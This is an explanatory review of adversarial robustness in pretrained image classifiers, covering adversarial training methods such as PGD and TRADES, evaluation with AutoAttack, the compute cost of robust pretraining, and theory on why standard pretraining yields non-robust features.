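# Adversarial robustness in pretrained checkpoints and how fine-tuning can add it

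## Checkpoints, adversarial examples and adversarial training

A checkpoint is the saved set of weights of a trained neural network. Laboratories and companies publish checkpoints trained on large general datasets (pretraining), and other people adapt them to narrower tasks, such as telling bird species apart, with far fewer labelled examples (fine-tuning). Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, describe this as the standard workflow in machine learning. Fine-tuning converges faster than training from random weights, takes less computation and generalizes better, especially where labelled data are scarce. The researchers also point out that nearly all widely used checkpoints in public repositories are non-robust, meaning that they offer no protection against adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has changed slightly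 to make the model get them wrong.

The main known defence is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on adversarial examples generated against its current version at each step. A robust checkpoint is one whose pretraining included adversarial training, while a standard checkpoint was pretrained only on unmodified data. Most people start from a standard checkpoint, so if they want robustness, they usually have to add it during fine-tuning.

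### Reusing a checkpoint

An image classifier has two parts. The backbone, which holds nearly all the weights, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. The output layer turns those features into one score per class, and the softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The classes in the pretraining data rarely match those of the new task, so the user replaces the output layer with a new one that has random weights.

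The remaining choice is which weights to train. Full fine-tuning trains all of them, including the backbone. Linear probing trains only the new output layer and keeps the backbone frozen. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains the output layer and a small set of added or selected weights, while keeping most of the network frozen.

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compares four parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods. Adapters are small modules inserted in every layer. LoRA keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, which have far fewer entries to learn. Bias tuning updates only the constant terms that each layer adds to its output. Visual prompt tuning feeds extra learned vectors into each attention block, alongside those that represent the image.

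All these protocols work with unmodified data, which is ordinary fine-tuning, or with adversarial training, which is robust fine-tuning.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier correctly assigns an input x to class c, then another input z is an adversarial example for x when the classifier scores some class other than c highest at z, z lies within distance ε of x, and z is a valid input (for an image, every pixel value must be in the range from black to white).

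The meaning of the perturbation budget, ε, depends on how distance is measured. Most work on images uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value, with ε at 4/255 or 8/255. On a scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large benchmark of robust fine-tuning, uses budgets of 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1, which are not comparable with 4/255. Any such budget is a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", which nobody has defined in a form that a computer can check.

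A linear classifier is the easiest place to see why such small changes can matter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) worked out the general case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose the classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. An attacker who wants to lower the total subtracts ε from every pixel value with a positive weight and adds ε to every one with a negative weight. Each change is tiny, but together they lower the total by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of pixel values.

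A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. With an average absolute weight of 0.001 and ε = 4/255 (about 0.0157 on a scale from 0 to 1), the shift is 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0157, or about 2.4. An image that scored a fairly comfortable 0.5 for "cat" now scores about −1.9. (The shift is a little smaller if some pixels were already fully black or white.)

Random noise of the same size would do almost nothing. If the direction of each change were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and for weights of equal size the typical shift would be about 0.006, nearly 400 times smaller than the adversarial shift. Random noise is also less effective for training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained on randomly perturbed images still misclassified 86% of adversarial images, compared with 18% for a network trained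 on adversarial examples.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same explanation to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that count against this. Even within a small perturbation of an input, the networks were markedly non-linear, and more so along the direction of the attack than along random directions. The arithmetic above therefore shows how many small changes can add up to a large one, but it is not a settled account of why deep networks fail.

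### The adversarial training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) as small as possible over pairs of an input x and its label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

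For each training image, the objective uses the change δ within the budget that makes the loss largest. Training then seeks the weights θ that minimize the average of these worst losses. Robust fine-tuning has the same objective, but θ starts from the checkpoint and training updates only the weights that the protocol allows to change.

Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

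$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left( x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y) \right) \right)$$

Mądry and colleagues ran seven steps of PGD on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. They used a step size of α = 2 and a budget of ε = 8, both on the scale from 0 to 255. Suppose one pixel value in an image of a ship is originally 100. PGD begins at a random point within the budget, so this value might start at 103.

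1. Gradient. With the weights held fixed, backpropagation computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. Suppose the result for this value is +0.0004, so that a brighter pixel means a slightly higher loss.
2. Sign. PGD discards the size of the gradient and keeps only +1. Every value then moves by the same amount, which suits a budget that caps each value separately.
3. Step. Adding 2 × (+1) takes the value from 103 to 105.
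4. Projection (the Π in the formula). The budget allows anything from 92 to 108, so 105 stands. If the gradient keeps its sign, the next two steps lead to 107 and then 109, and projection pulls 109 back to 108.

After the seventh step, the network trains on the altered image with its true label, "ship". When the original image comes up again, PGD starts over because the weights have changed. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, and these passes account for most of the extra computation in adversarial training.

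Danskin's theorem would guarantee that training on the output of PGD lowers the worst-case loss if the function were smooth and the inner maximum exact, but neither condition holds here, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment. The adversarial loss fell steadily during training, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly. A gradient-based attack is therefore unlikely to find a much higher loss, though isolated worse points could still exist. An attack with a single gradient step takes less compute, but at large perturbation budgets, networks trained on it learned to handle that attack and showed no robustness to PGD.

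### TRADES

The most common alternative objective comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They observe that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it gets the unmodified input wrong already (natural error), or it gets it right but the input lies within ε of the decision boundary, so that an attacker can push it across (boundary error). The robust error is exactly the sum of the two. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

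$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f(x), y) + \beta \, \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left( f(x) \,\|\, f(x') \right)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the unmodified image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to penalize any difference between the predictions for the image and for its worst neighbour. The second term does not use the label, so it penalizes changes in the prediction regardless of whether the prediction is correct.

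Raising the weight β increases accuracy under PGD but lowers it on unmodified images. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.1, it reached 91.3% accuracy on unmodified images and 26.5% under PGD. With β = 5, the figures were 81.7% and 50.6%.

They also construct a case in which accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. The inputs lie on a line cut into stripes of width ε, and the label alternates from stripe to stripe. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can always move an input into the next stripe, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. The example proves that the conflict can exist, but it doesn't show how much of the accuracy loss on real photographs is inevitable.

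### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may apply any perturbation within the budget. (Ngnawé and colleagues add expected robustness, an average over all perturbation sizes from zero to the budget.)

Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy because nobody can try every perturbation. Studies instead report accuracy against a particular attack, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, but its accuracy was 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps.

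The gap can be far larger under gradient masking, where a model has adversarial examples but its gradients don't lead to them. Croce and Hein show that this can happen when a classifier's raw scores are very large, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss then rounds to zero and PGD makes no progress. Dividing all the scores by a constant makes PGD work again without changing any of the classifier's decisions. On the published model they used to show this, accuracy was 79.7% under their improved version of PGD, run on the cross-entropy loss, and 40.2% under their full set of attacks.

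AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, is now the usual test of adversarial robustness. It has no settings for the user to tune, because poorly tuned attacks had often made models look more robust than they were. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search guided by the model's scores instead of gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

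Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defence papers, excluding defences that use randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one model, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 defended models, therefore lists each model's AutoAttack figure beside the best known accuracy.

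Later defences can also show gradient masking. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained models on CIFAR-100 (similar images, but a hundred classes) with identical settings and different random seeds. One run scored 24.4% against ten steps of PGD and 20.3% against AutoAttack. Another looked better against PGD, at 28.7%, but scored only 10.4% against AutoAttack. Seven of ten seeds showed signs of gradient masking when β was 3, and none did when it was raised to 6. A comparison of fine-tuning methods that relies on a short PGD attack can therefore rank them wrongly, at least when TRADES is among them.

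### Other kinds of failure

Adversarial robustness is narrower than general reliability. Natural corruptions such as blur, sensor noise, snow or JPEG compression also degrade images, but nobody chooses them to defeat a particular model. In distribution shift, the inputs come from a different source than the training data, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Robustness to one of these problems is weak evidence of robustness to the others. For example, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites earlier work in which robustness to synthetic corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness to natural shifts, though more strongly when the tests covered a broad range of corruptions.

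An attacker plants a backdoor while a model is being trained, for instance by adding doctored images to the training data, and the model then misbehaves whenever a secret trigger appears. Adversarial examples work without such tampering.

### Inherited or acquired robustness

A fine-tuned model's resistance to attack may come from the checkpoint, from fine-tuning, or from both. If it comes mostly from the checkpoint, practitioners need one of the few robust checkpoints and a fine-tuning method that changes it as little as possible. If fine-tuning can supply the robustness, they can start from almost any public checkpoint, and the main concern is how much clean accuracy they lose.

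To separate the robustness that comes from the checkpoint from the robustness that fine-tuning adds, Hua and colleagues fine-tune the same robust checkpoint twice, once on unmodified data and once with adversarial training. Ordinary fine-tuning adds no robustness, so the first model's robust accuracy must come from the checkpoint. They attribute the second model's extra robust accuracy to adversarial fine-tuning. This split is approximate because a robust checkpoint may also make further robustness easier to acquire, and that benefit would be counted as part of fine-tuning's contribution. Fine-tuning a standard checkpoint provides a complementary test, because it has little or no robustness to pass on.

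## The cost of robust pretraining and the supply of robust checkpoints

Adversarial training multiplies the computation in every training step, and pretraining has far more steps than fine-tuning. The multiplier depends mainly on K, the number of PGD steps in each attack.

### The compute overhead

An ordinary training step runs the network forwards once to compute the loss and backwards once to compute the gradients. A K-step attack adds K more forward and backward passes before each weight update, so by a simple count, an adversarial training step takes K + 1 times as much compute as an ordinary one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses K = 10, which makes it 11 times as much.

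This count is somewhat too high, because an attack needs less from its backward pass than a weight update does. A weight update requires two sets of gradients: those for the activations, which carry the error signal from each layer to the one before it, and those for the weights. Each set takes about as much work as a forward pass. If a forward pass costs 1 unit, an ordinary training step therefore costs about 3. The attack holds the weights fixed and only needs the error signal to reach the pixels, so each attack step costs 2 units. The ratio of an adversarial step to an ordinary one is then

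$$\frac{3 + 2K}{3}$$

which is 7.7 at K = 10. Code gets this saving only if it tells the software to skip the weight gradients during the attack. Otherwise the software computes them and throws them away.

Published estimates are in the same range. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* puts the overhead at 10 times for K = 10, and *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training often adds "5x to 10x more compute". A total of 5 to 10 times the compute of standard training corresponds to 4 to 9 attack steps by the simple count, or 6 to 13 by the finer one.

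TRADES takes slightly more compute because its weight update uses the unmodified image as well as the attacked one. The same reasoning gives a ratio of (6 + 2K)/3, or 8.7 at K = 10. Existing implementations also keep both forward passes in memory at once, which *A Guide to Robust Generalization* describes as a limitation for large networks.

Freezing the backbone greatly reduces the compute needed for ordinary training but saves little on the attack, because the attack's gradients must still pass through the whole network to reach the pixels. Ordinary linear probing takes little more than one forward pass per image (1 unit), while robust linear probing with K attack steps takes 2K + 1 units. At K = 10, that is about 21 times the compute of ordinary linear probing, though still less than robust full fine-tuning.

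Overheads of this size are manageable in fine-tuning because it processes relatively few images. The largest training set in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a collection of car photographs, has 6,922 images, so 50 passes over it process about 346,000 images, counting repeats. Pretraining on web data can process billions.

### What ΔCLIP cost

Wang and colleagues used adversarial training at that scale to produce ΔCLIP, a robust version of CLIP. CLIP, originally from OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder, which learn from captioned images to give each image and its caption similar vectors. For ΔCLIP, PGD altered the images so that they matched the wrong captions, and the image encoder learned to match them to the correct captions. The images came from DataComp-1B, a collection gathered from the internet.

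The researchers split the run into three stages, increasing the image size and the number of attack steps from one stage to the next. ΔCLIP's image encoder cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and processes each patch as one unit, so the number of patches is a rough measure of the work per image. The last two columns are calculated from the published schedule.

| Image size (pixels) | Images seen | Attack steps | Budget (ℓ∞) | Patches per image | Total patches | Cost relative to clean training |
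|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 | 64 | 327.7 billion | 2.3 to 3 times |
| 224 × 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 | 256 | 131.1 billion | 3 to 4 times |
| 336 × 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 | 576 | 73.7 billion | 3.7 to 5 times |

When each stage is weighted by its patch count, the finer formula gives the whole run 2.7 times the compute of the same schedule without attacks, and the simple formula gives 3.5 times. Both figures are well below the usual 5 to 10 times. Wang and colleagues report that the run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. At these ratios, a run without attacks would have taken two to two and a half days on the same machines.

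The estimate leaves several things out:

- Attention layers compare every patch with every other, so large images cost more than their patch count suggests. This pushes the ratio up a little, because the stages with large images also have the most attack steps.
- The training objective included a captioning loss, whose cost the patch count ignores. Time spent loading data and passing it between chips is missing too.
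- The researchers had already trained the text encoder on clean data with the same schedule, and they kept it frozen during the adversarial run. If that earlier run included an image encoder of the same size, the project as a whole cost 3.7 to 4.5 clean runs.

Small images and short attacks both reduced the compute needed for the run. If all 5.76 billion images had been 336 pixels wide and every attack had taken ten steps, the run would have needed 18 to 20 times as much compute, or more than four months on the same pod. The smaller images account for a factor of about six, and the shorter attacks for a factor of about three. Only the shorter attacks bring the compute for robust pretraining much closer to that of ordinary pretraining, because smaller images reduce both by a similar proportion.

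Training with short attacks can fail. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against single-step attacks with large perturbations had no robustness to PGD. Later single-step methods avoid that collapse but still score lower than methods that use more compute. In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 results from October 2024, as copied by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, two fast single-step methods reach robust accuracies of 43.2% and 43.9% with an 18-layer residual network, while other entries with 18-layer networks reach 51% to 58.5%. Several of those entries also used additional training images, so attack length explains only part of the gap. For ΔCLIP, training with attacks of two to four steps was enough to keep 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet under 100-step attacks at 4/255.

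### Costs other than compute

Robust pretraining also tends to lower clean accuracy, which affects every user of the checkpoint, including those who never face an attacker. In the same RobustBench results, an undefended WideResNet-28-10 (a common convolutional network) classifies 94.8% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly and none under attack. Four defended networks of the same architecture from 2019 and 2020 have clean accuracies between 87.1% and 89.7%. More computation and data can apparently recover much of the lost accuracy. The top entry on RobustBench's official leaderboard in April 2026 reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy, but it is a much larger network, and its training included 300 million synthetic images.

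Tuning adds to the total compute before the final run starts. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used about seven GPU-years, six of them on prototypes, ablation studies and early results. Those runs were fine-tuning, where a failure wastes little compute. Gradient masking under TRADES can depend on the random seed alone, but a team whose single pretraining run occupies a large cluster for a week is unlikely to repeat it with other seeds to check for this.

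Measuring robustness also takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues tested ΔCLIP with two attacks of 100 steps each. By the same count, that is up to 400 times the compute needed to classify an image. They ran the attacks on 1,000 random images from each dataset but measured clean accuracy on all the images.

A publisher must also choose a threat model, meaning the kind and size of attack to defend against, before anyone knows what the checkpoint will be used for. This choice affects accuracy even on images that haven't been attacked. RobustBench lists two versions of a large network from the paper *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, with the same architecture and apparently the same recipe apart from the threat model. The version trained against ℓ2 attacks has an accuracy of 95.7% on clean images and 88.2% on images with natural corruptions, while the ℓ∞ version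 has 92.2% and 82.8%. A user who mostly worries about bad weather would therefore prefer the ℓ2 version, but one who expects ℓ∞ attacks would need the other. For ΔCLIP, Wang and colleagues defended only against changes to the image and left attacks on the text for future work.

Fine-tuning leaves these decisions to someone who knows the application. Developers of a hospital system and a content filter can adapt the same standard checkpoint with different perturbation budgets, or with none.

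### The supply of robust checkpoints

RobustBench lists many defended models, but most are poor starting points for other tasks. In the October 2024 copy, the main CIFAR-10 table alone has 75 defended entries, which were trained to sort 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes. Progress at the top of that table has also been slow, as the two leading entries in April 2026 both dated from 2024.

Models trained on ImageNet are more useful for transfer. Singh, Croce and Hein note in the slides for *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) that researchers had studied adversarial training thoroughly on CIFAR and on ResNets (an older family of convolutional networks), but had hardly explored it on ImageNet with newer architectures. They plot their own robust ConvNeXt and vision transformer (ViT) models against earlier ones based on ResNet, Swin, XCiT and RobArch. The plot covers sizes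 from 20 to 110 million parameters and robust accuracies from 28% to 56%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) mentions larger adversarially trained models, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, with roughly 200 million parameters each.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 backbones, only five of which are robust: a ResNet-50, two sizes of ConvNeXt, a small DeiT (a type of vision transformer) and a ViT-Base. Singh and colleagues supplied four, and the fifth came from an academic software library released in 2019. None belongs to the benchmark's smallest class, 5 to 10 million parameters, which suits cheap or fast hardware, and the benchmark's creators knew of no robust checkpoint of that size.

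The robust and standard backbones also differ in their training data. All five robust ones were trained on ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million images, while some of the standard ones were trained on two billion captioned images. Differences between a robust and a standard checkpoint from this pool may therefore reflect the amount of data as well as the training method.

Standard checkpoints are also easier to obtain. All 35 standard backbones in the benchmark have an identifier on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models, and 31 come from timm, a popular library of pretrained image models. Four of the five robust backbones have no identifier in the benchmark's list of official identifiers. Users can't load these four by name in one line of code, as they usually can with the others, though the weights may still be available.

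ΔCLIP is an exception in both data and availability. The largest version is on Hugging Face under a licence that permits commercial use, and it loads through OpenCLIP, a standard library for such models. Users downloaded it 133 times in a month in early 2025 (Hugging Face, *delta_clip_h14_336*). A smaller version for 224-pixel images had 27 downloads (Hugging Face, *delta_clip_l14_224*). Bartoldson, Wang and Kailkhura (2024, *Double Visual Defense*) released the code in December 2024, so another group with enough chips could repeat or change the recipe.

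Some checkpoints fall between the two categories. Researchers adversarially fine-tune a standard CLIP model on ImageNet and publish the result for others to adapt. TeCoA and FARE, the two methods that Wang and colleagues compare with ΔCLIP, work this way. So does QT-AFT, which pairs the ImageNet images with detailed machine-written captions, according to Hugging Face's *QT-AFT* page. These models give users a backbone with some robustness, and their adversarial training uses about a million images instead of billions. Because the original pretraining was non-robust, evidence about these models concerns robust fine-tuning.

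### Why publishers rarely train robust checkpoints

The published explanations come from robustness researchers, who cite computation first. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* attributes the difficulty of scaling up to the computation that the attacks require. Wang and colleagues say the developers of TeCoA and FARE adapted an existing CLIP, instead of training a new one, for the same reason. Ngnawé and colleagues add that pretraining usually aims for general-purpose features, and that people often leave robustness to be added downstream. For this they cite *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, an academic benchmark that shares an author with their paper. The benchmark supports their account of how the field divides the work, but it doesn't report any large publisher's reasons.

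Cost probably doesn't fully explain why robust checkpoints are scarce. ΔCLIP came from a university and a US government laboratory, with cloud credits covering part of the computing, and its robust training cost roughly three times as much as a clean run. A large technology company could afford that, but it could spend the same money on a bigger model or more data. That would help nearly all of its users, whereas robustness mainly helps the minority who expect an attacker. Lower clean accuracy would also count against a robust checkpoint in comparisons on ordinary benchmarks. Both motives are inferences from who pays and who benefits.

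Demand is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues believe that ΔCLIP can replace ordinary CLIP in many applications, yet its two versions together had only 160 downloads in the month recorded. That was soon after release, so the low figure could reflect obscurity as easily as lack of interest in robustness.

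## Theory: what standard pretraining rewards

The usual argument for leaving robustness until fine-tuning has three steps:

1. The pretraining loss has no worst-case term, so it does not favour robust features over fragile ones.
2. Pretraining can therefore produce features that are general, meaning useful for many tasks, but not robust.
3. The best time to add robustness is therefore during fine-tuning, separately for each task.

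Theory and small experiments mostly support the claims about the loss and the features. The conclusion about when to add robustness needs further support, because adversarial pretraining would add the missing term to the loss. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* calls robust fine-tuning "a more efficient alternative", but compares it with adversarial training from random weights, not with robust pretraining.

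### More data without an attacker

The standard pretraining loss has no worst-case term, but robustness could still emerge as a side effect, for instance from a very large amount of data. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tested this on a small scale in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 unlabelled images, then added these to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A network trained on the combined set with the ordinary loss was 96.4% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under PGD at 8/255.

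With the TRADES loss, the same images gave 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% under attack, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. More data therefore helped, but only when the loss included an attacker. (Standard CLIP, which saw far more images in pretraining, also has a robust accuracy of zero.)

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give the standard account of why this happens. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For a task with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

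$$\mathbb{E}\left[ y \cdot f(x) \right] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is γ-robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \min_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta) \right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation. In this framework, ordinary training uses any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not the correlation would hold under attack.

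To show that real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features predicted the labels. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a target class at random, and altered the image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class. They then labelled the image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might have the label "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the normal data.

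In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong target. If all the dogs have the label "cat", a network that relies on the visible shape of a dog will learn to call dogs cats and fail on the test set. The new network still reached 43.7% test accuracy. On a version of ImageNet simplified to a few broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

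With random targets, some of the accuracy may come from robust features, because the alterations can leave faint traces of those features. Fixed targets largely remove this problem, since robust features then point to the wrong class. Another limitation is that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

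Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features are useful across training methods. They built CIFAR-10 datasets containing only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways: ordinary supervised training, contrastive learning (matching different views of the same image), filling in masked patches, and removing noise from images. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for the non-robust dataset and 0.791 for the robust one. Non-robust features worked well mainly in supervised training, so Li and colleagues regard them as shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

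Even if that is right and a backbone that suits many tasks relies on robust features, the same study suggests that it may not resist attacks. Li and colleagues trained networks on robust-only images without adversarial training, then tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255. Such images had produced useful features under all four training methods, but accuracy under attack was only 0.23% for the weakest method and 12.4% for one supervised network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* similarly reports 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255 for ordinary training on a robust-only dataset, against 61.6% for adversarial training.

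These figures weaken another claim by Ilyas and colleagues, that ordinary training on robust-only images is enough for good robust accuracy. They are also direct evidence that features can be general without being robust.

### A model with one strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model in which the most accurate classifier is also fragile. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

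With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.

If an attacker shifts each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label, the average of the weak features has mean −0.03y, and its sign is right only about 0.1% of the time. The same attack can reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, but this doesn't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

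Using both kinds of feature doesn't help much if the goal is clean accuracy. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by the evidence it provides, measured in log-odds. On a typical input, the weak features together contribute about 18 towards the right answer, and the strong feature contributes about 2.9 when it is right. The classifier's clean accuracy is 99.95%. Under attack, the weak features contribute about −18 and outweigh the strong feature, so accuracy falls below 1%.

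Tsipras and colleagues prove that no other classifier can avoid the conflict. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks the same as an unmodified input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier must give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. These attacked inputs make up 95% of attacked data, while the unmodified inputs they match make up 5% of clean data. Robust accuracy can therefore be at most 95/5 = 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

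They also prove that a linear classifier trained on the ordinary loss learns the fragile solution, while adversarial training makes it rely on the strong feature. With 10,000 weak features, the proof requires η to be at least 0.04, slightly more than in the example.

Real images may not require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic", because images from different classes that lie very close together are too rare to appear in standard test sets. If so, a classifier could be both accurate and robust on those sets.

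The argument about pretraining holds whichever side of this dispute is right. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet standard training still finds an accurate but fragile one. The ordinary loss does not reward robustness, even when the robust classifier is just as accurate.

### The data needed for robust learning

Robust learning can also require more examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies inputs with d values. Each value is a signal of about size 1, whose sign depends on the class, plus random noise with a standard deviation of order d^(1/4). The noise in each value is far larger than the signal, but the values together still reveal the class.

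With a suitable noise level, one labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy at a budget of ε requires ε²√d examples, up to constants and a factor of log d. With too few examples, no learning algorithm can achieve robust accuracy much above 50%, which a classifier gets by always giving the same answer.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from:

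- Suppose the learner averages n examples, after flipping the signs of those from one class, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight then contains noise of about d^(1/4)/√n.
- When this noise is larger than the signal, the attacker can shift the score by the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, or about ε × d × d^(1/4)/√n.
- The signals in the d values add up to a score of about d. The attacker's shift is smaller than this only when n is greater than ε²√d.

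The theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so it shows how the number of images required grows but not how many are needed. If the input dimension quadruples, robust learning needs about twice as many examples, while clean learning still needs only one.

This gap depends on the data. When every input value is either +1 or −1, a classifier can first round each value to the nearer of the two, which removes any small perturbation. One example is then enough for robust learning too. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this is why robustness is relatively easy on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. On CIFAR-10, they adversarially trained a network that fitted the whole training set even under attack but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so it was mostly the robustness that failed to generalize.

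The need for more data is a reason to add robustness before fine-tuning, when labelled examples are often scarce. However, Carmon and colleagues prove that in the same model the extra examples need no labels. A learner can train an ordinary classifier on its few labelled examples, use it to label the remaining inputs, and train a robust classifier on the result. This helps users who can collect many unlabelled images from the same source. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues also assumes that the learner starts with no information about the classes, whereas a checkpoint may already contain some.

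### Robustness with a frozen backbone

After linear probing, an attacker can change the prediction only by changing the features that the frozen backbone computes. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, turn this into a bound. Let g be the backbone and W the weights of the output layer. Their adversarial sensitivity score is the average, over a set of images, of the furthest that an attack can move the features:

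$$\mathrm{AS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\| < \varepsilon} \left\| g(x_i+\delta) - g(x_i) \right\|_2$$

The average increase in loss under attack is then at most C × L(W) × AS. The constant C limits how quickly the loss can change as the class scores change, and L(W) measures the size of the output weights. For cross-entropy, C = 2 and L(W) is the length of the longest row of W. The bound requires a linear output layer and a loss for which such a C exists. Nern and colleagues extend the bound from a fixed set of images to new ones by also assuming that the loss has an upper limit and adding a term for sampling error.

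A second theorem concerns individual predictions. If f(x) = Wg(x) gives the class scores and the predicted class is y, no attack can change the prediction as long as

$$\left\| g(x+\delta) - g(x) \right\|_2 \le \min_{j \ne y} \frac{f(x)_y - f(x)_j}{\left\| W_y - W_j \right\|_2}$$

for every allowed δ. The right-hand side is the distance in feature space from the input to the nearest decision boundary. If the nearest boundary is 0.5 away and no attack can move the features by more than 0.4, the prediction is safe.

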